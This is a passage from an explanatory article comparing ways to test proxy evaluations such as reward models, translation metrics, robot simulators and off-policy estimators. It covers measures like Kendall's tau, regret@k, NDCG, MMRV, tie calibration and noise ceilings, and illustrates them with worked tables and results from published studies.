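| Regret as a share of the range | 0.75 | 0.04 |

The proxy is as useless as before for choosing among the good candidates, and following it still loses 3 points. But all four measures of agreement now look good, because most pairs contain at least one bad candidate. The last row shows that regret can also mislead if the tester divides it by the gap between the best and worst candidates, as some benchmarks do.

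Collections of models often include a few that are much worse than the rest, and these can account for most of the measured correlation. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results, for instance, came mostly from one very bad reward model. Researchers also often add versions of a policy from the start of its training, which almost any proxy will rank last.

Dropping the weak candidates can lower the correlation even for a good proxy, because noise then makes up more of the remaining differences. A tester can avoid choosing one range by reporting pairwise accuracy separately for small and large true gaps. In the example, accuracy would be 50 percent for gaps of up to 4 points and 100 percent for gaps of 10 or more. Someone using the proxy to weed out bad candidates can rely on the large-gap figure, while someone choosing from a shortlist needs the small-gap figure.

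### Which mistakes count?

Kendall's tau counts every wrong pair equally. One alternative is *top-k overlap*, the number of candidates that the proxy's top $k$ and the true top $k$ have in common. Another is *regret at k*, which suits somebody who can afford to test $k$ candidates properly and keep the best:

$$\text{regret@}k = \max_i t_i - \max_{j \in \text{top } k} t_j,$$

where the top $k$ are the candidates with the highest proxy scores. With $k = 1$ this is ordinary regret.

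Search engines are often judged by *normalised discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG), which gives more weight to higher places. If $t_{(k)}$ is the true score of the candidate that the proxy puts in place $k$, then

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{t_{(k)}}{\log_2(k+1)},$$

and NDCG divides this by the value for the correct order. *Personalized RewardBench* uses measures with the same aim, giving more weight to the order of the best reward models when it compares its own ranking with the results of best-of-n and PPO.

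The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), which comes from robotics, weights each wrong pair by the true gap. For each candidate, it takes the largest true gap to any candidate that the proxy puts on the wrong side of it, then averages over candidates:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \; |t_i - t_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the proxy misorders } i \text{ and } j].$$

Here are the results for the original five candidates, A to E, which have true scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 82.

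| | Kendall's tau | NDCG | Top-2 overlap | Regret@1 | Regret@2 | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy 1 (halves everything) | 1.0 | 1.000 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proxy 2 (swaps the top two) | 0.8 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Proxy 3 (swaps the bottom two) | 0.8 | 0.998 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Proxy 4 (overrates the worst) | 0.2 | 0.917 | 1 | 32 | 0 | 24.8 |

Regret and MMRV rank Proxies 2 and 3 differently. Proxy 3 misorders A and B, which are 10 points apart, so its MMRV is five times Proxy 2's. But nobody looking for the best candidate would pick A or B, so the mistake doesn't affect their choice. MMRV suits a developer who may need to compare any two candidates, while regret suits one who only wants the best.

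Proxy 4 ranks the worst candidate first but still has an NDCG of 0.917, mainly because even the worst candidate has a true score of 50. Subtracting 50 from every true score would lower the NDCG to 0.73 without changing anything about the choice. NDCG therefore requires scores with a meaningful zero, which reward models don't have.

Top-k overlap is easy to understand, but it ignores the order within the shortlist and treats missing the best model the same as missing the fifth best. In Thellmann and colleagues' study of Nordic and Baltic tests, an overlap of three out of five occurred with Kendall's tau values from 0.51 to 0.82.

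Regret at 2 is zero for all four proxies because E is always on the shortlist. But testing Proxy 4's shortlist also means trying A, which could be dangerous if the candidates are medical treatments. *SCOPE-RL* (2023), a software library for testing such choices, therefore also reports the worst score among the top $k$ and the share of those scores that fall below a safety requirement. If the requirement is 60, half of Proxy 4's shortlist fails it and none of Proxy 2's does.

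*Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) combines benefit and risk in one number borrowed from finance:

$$\text{SharpeRatio@}k = \frac{\text{best true score in the top } k - \text{score of the current policy}}{\text{standard deviation of the true scores in the top } k}.$$

If the current policy is worth 60, this ratio is 22 for Proxy 2's shortlist of two and about 1.4 for Proxy 4's. But dividing by the spread can give a high ratio to mediocre candidates with similar scores. A shortlist with scores of 70 and 70.5 would get 42, although both candidates are worse than D and E. Reporting the best and worst scores separately avoids this problem.

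Regret also has a weakness, because it depends on very few candidates. A proxy that picks at random from five has a one-in-five chance of zero regret. This matters little for a reward model, because the tester can average over thousands of prompts. But a benchmark usually produces only one ranking of models, so its single regret figure is mostly luck. Kendall's tau at least uses every pair of models.

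### Robot simulators

Li, Hsu and colleagues introduced MMRV in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024). Testing a robot's policy in the real world is slow and expensive, so they built simulated versions of real test set-ups. They wanted the simulator to rank policies in the same order as real tests, so that developers could use it to guide their work, but they didn't aim to reproduce real success rates exactly.

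They objected to the usual correlations. Pearson correlation is lower when the relationship is curved, even if the order is perfect, and small errors can change it drastically when the policies are about equally good. Spearman correlation treats swapping two nearly equal policies the same as swapping a good policy with a poor one, even though the first swap may be due to noise in the real tests.

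On six policies and three groups of tasks, they compared their simulator with a proxy that takes fewer resources, the error in predicting actions in held-out demonstrations.

| Proxy | Average MMRV | Average Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.375 | 0.308 |
| Simulator with randomly varied appearance | 0.143 | 0.778 |
| Simulator matched to the real scene | 0.056 | 0.924 |

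MMRV is in the same unit as the true score. For the matched simulator, a policy's worst misordering therefore involved a real difference in success rate of about 6 percentage points on average, compared with 38 when prediction error was the proxy. One of the six policies was taken from the very beginning of its training, which makes a high Pearson correlation easier to get.

Because MMRV is measured in units of real performance, it depends on the candidates as well as the simulator. If five policies have success rates within 2 percentage points of each other, even a simulator that reverses their order can't have an MMRV above 0.02. That is reasonable for someone choosing among those five, but the low value is little evidence that the simulator could rank other policies.

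The formula also treats tied policies inconsistently. If the simulator gives two policies the same score, the original definition counts a violation for the worse policy but none for the better one. A broken simulator in which every policy fails gives no information about how the policies rank, yet it would have an MMRV of 13.6 on the five candidates above, about half of Proxy 4's 24.8.

Like other ranking measures, MMRV ignores errors in the level of the scores. Li and colleagues tried seven methods of making the simulated scene look realistic, using three policies that open and close drawers. Five of the seven methods had the same MMRV, 0.087, even though their average gap between real and simulated success rates ranged from 20 to 33 percentage points.

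*AutoEval* (2025), which tests real robots without human supervision, also uses MMRV. *MANIGUARD* (2026) is a newer benchmark for robot safety, and its results depend heavily on which true score is used. Simulation ranked three policies in the same order as reality in all four settings, and the correlation for the rate of safe successes was 0.88. For the rate of safety violations, the correlation was only 0.09, and two of the six clear orderings in simulation held in reality. With three policies and 30 attempts per setting, these figures are rough. Still, a developer could use the simulator to choose the policy that most often finishes a task safely, but not to estimate how often it will break a safety rule.

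### Ties

The robot results show that close candidates need careful treatment, a problem that machine translation researchers have studied the longest. They score translations with automatic metrics because human judgement is expensive, then test each metric by comparing its scores with human judgements. Testing a reward model is so similar that *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) urges the two fields to work together on evaluation.

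*To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi et al., 2021) tested metrics by their pairwise accuracy on translation systems. Pairwise accuracy fits the common decision of whether to replace the current system with a new one. The paper found that BLEU, the traditional metric based on matching word sequences, was less accurate than newer metrics learned from data.

Pairwise accuracy is harder to define for translations of a single sentence, because people often find two translations equally good. A metric that gives scores with many decimal places will almost never produce a tie, while a language model asked for a score out of 100 will produce many. Suppose people judge ten pairs and rate four of them as ties. A fine-grained metric orders the other six correctly but produces no ties. A coarse metric correctly scores all four ties as ties and orders four of the other pairs correctly, but wrongly scores the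 last two as ties.

| Treatment of ties | Fine-grained metric | Coarse metric |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore pairs that people tie, and count the metric's ties as wrong | 100% | 67% |
| Ignore every pair with a tie | 100% | 100% |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Count a tie as correct when people also tie | 60% | 80% |

*Kendall's tau-b* is the usual version of tau for data with ties. It divides by the number of untied pairs on each side instead of by all pairs:

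$$\tau_b = \frac{\text{correct} - \text{wrong}}{\sqrt{(\text{pairs untied by people})(\text{pairs untied by the metric})}}.$$

Either metric can win, depending on how ties are counted, which many papers mention only briefly. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, recommend giving credit for correctly predicted ties, as in the last row. To be fair to fine-grained metrics, they add *tie calibration*, which treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold. The threshold is the one that gives the metric its highest accuracy. If the fine-grained metric's four smallest gaps are on the four pairs that people tie, calibration raises its accuracy from 60 to 100 percent.

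Whether a missed tie matters depends on the decision. In best-of-n, either of two equally good translations is an equally good choice, so only the first row's treatment of human ties makes sense there. A company that pays people to resolve close cases needs to know which cases are close.

For whole systems, exact ties are rare but uncertain orders are common. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed *soft pairwise accuracy*. For each pair of systems, they calculate a p-value from the human scores and another from the metric's scores, each testing whether the first system is better. The measure is

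$$\text{SPA} = 1 - \text{average of } |p_{\text{human}} - p_{\text{metric}}| \text{ over all pairs}.$$

If the human and metric p-values are 0.45 and 0.55, they favor opposite orders, but only weakly, so the pair loses 0.1 instead of a full point. If they are 0.01 and 0.99, it loses 0.98. A metric can also lose credit when its order is correct. For example, if the human p-value is 0.40 and the metric's is 0.01, the pair loses 0.39 because the human judgments show much less certainty about the order. Soft pairwise accuracy depends on how many sentences the testers use, because p-values do.

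The metrics competition at the Conference on Machine Translation adopted both ideas in 2024. It used soft pairwise accuracy to test how well metrics rank systems, and accuracy with tie calibration to test how well they rank translations of the same sentence.

### How much agreement is possible?

A proxy can't be expected to agree perfectly with a noisy measure. The *noise ceiling* is the agreement that two separate samples of the true measure reach with each other. When two models with true accuracies of 51 and 49 percent each answer 1,000 separate questions, the test ranks them correctly 81 percent of the time. Two such tests agree with each other only when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

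$$0.81^2 + 0.19^2 \approx 0.69.$$

With 4,000 questions per model, agreement between repeated tests rises to about 92 percent. A proxy that agrees with the shorter test 69 percent of the time is as good as repeating that test.

A proxy can exceed the noise ceiling. One that always gave the right order would agree with the 1,000-question test 81 percent of the time, because only one side of the comparison would be noisy. Similarly, if two equally noisy samples have a Pearson correlation of 0.64, a perfect proxy would have a correlation of 0.8 with each of them.

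Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, used such a ceiling to check whether benchmarks for the same skill agree. Their tool takes a description of a use, such as "solving puzzles", and finds relevant questions among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites. They ranked eight models on these questions and compared the ranking with one from a benchmark made for that use. A low Kendall's tau could mean that the questions measure different things, or just that there are too few of them. To tell which, they made three comparisons, each averaged over 50 random draws:

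- the ranking on the retrieved questions against the ranking on an equally large sample from the dedicated benchmark;
- the ranking on a sample of that size against the ranking on the whole dedicated benchmark;
- the rankings on two samples of that size from the dedicated benchmark against each other.

They used the second comparison as their ceiling. This ceiling is slightly too high because the sample is part of the benchmark it is compared with. The third comparison is a fairer match for the first, but the second and third gave similar values in most cases, so the choice made little difference.

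For some uses, the retrieved questions agreed with the dedicated benchmark almost as well as the benchmark agreed with itself. For others, agreement was far below that ceiling and sometimes negative, even though people had judged the questions relevant. On questions about Hinduism, the best models on a multiple-choice test ranked near the bottom on text-completion questions. More questions of the same kinds wouldn't have fixed this, so a buyer would have to decide which kind is closer to the intended use. With only eight models, each tau rests on 28 pairs, so small differences between uses don't mean much.

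### Three measures applied to the same methods

The clearest way to test whether the choice of measure matters is to apply several measures to the same proxies. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) does this for *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how well a policy would perform using data recorded under a different policy. A hospital might use it to assess a new treatment rule from old patient records. The estimates are the proxies, and the true score is the reward the policy receives when it is run. Fu and colleagues could measure the true score because all their tasks were simulated.

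They scored each method by absolute error, Spearman correlation and regret. These are the medians over one of their two sets of tasks, with regret given as a share of the range between the best and worst policies.

| Method | Absolute error | Rank correlation | Regret@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 398 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Doubly robust | 412 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| DICE | 530 | −0.19 | 0.38 |
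| Variational power method | 586 | −0.05 | 0.28 |
| Importance sampling | 604 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

A different method does best on each measure. Importance sampling, which reweights the recorded outcomes to resemble what the new policy would have produced, has the largest error but the lowest regret. Fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a network to predict a policy's total reward, has the smallest error.

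However, the ranking of methods is not very secure. The medians for rank correlation cover only 25 of the 39 combinations of task and dataset, and the results for single tasks varied widely between repeats. Fu and colleagues' own summary uses averages of rescaled results instead of medians. In that summary, fitted Q-evaluation ranks first on regret as well as on error, but it still ranks below importance sampling and the doubly robust method on rank correlation.

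On their other set of tasks, where the data suited the policies better, the measures mostly agreed. The best method had the lowest median error, the highest median rank correlation and the lowest median regret. But single tasks could still be very different. In one, a simulated fish has to swim to a target:

| Method | Absolute error | Rank correlation | Regret@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation (distributional version) | 7.8 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
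| Variational power method | 31.3 | 0.56 | 0.02 |

The two methods rank the policies about equally well overall, and fitted Q-evaluation has only a quarter of the other method's error. But the best of its five top-ranked policies performs about halfway between the worst policy and the best, while the other method's top five included one of the very best. Fu and colleagues observed that where this version of fitted Q-evaluation does badly, it greatly overrates poor policies, which is the kind of error that moves them to the top of the ranking.

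Papers in this field still report all three measures, as *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) does. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) assigns absolute error for evaluating a policy, and regret and rank correlation for selecting one. It adds that before deploying the selected policy, a developer may still need an absolute measure to judge the cost and danger. The same division works for other proxies. A pass mark, for example, requires accurate scores near the mark.

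| Decision | What to test the proxy on | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Use the top candidate without further tests | Candidates that somebody might really choose | Regret@1, averaged over many lists |
| Try out k candidates and keep the best | The same | Regret@k, with the worst score in the top k if trials are risky |
| Decide whether to replace one system with another | Pairs of systems with realistic gaps | Pairwise accuracy by size of gap, or soft pairwise accuracy |
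| Compare many versions during development | Versions of similar quality | MMRV |
| Pick an answer by best-of-n | Answers to the same prompt from the model in use | Regret@1 for that n, averaged over prompts |
| Choose a reward for training a policy | Policies that training might reach | PPAC or another policy ranking, then the true score after a trial run |
| Publish a full ranking | All the candidates in it | Kendall's tau-b, next to the noise ceiling |
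| Apply a pass mark or work out a fair price | Candidates near the mark or price | Error in the scores or gaps |
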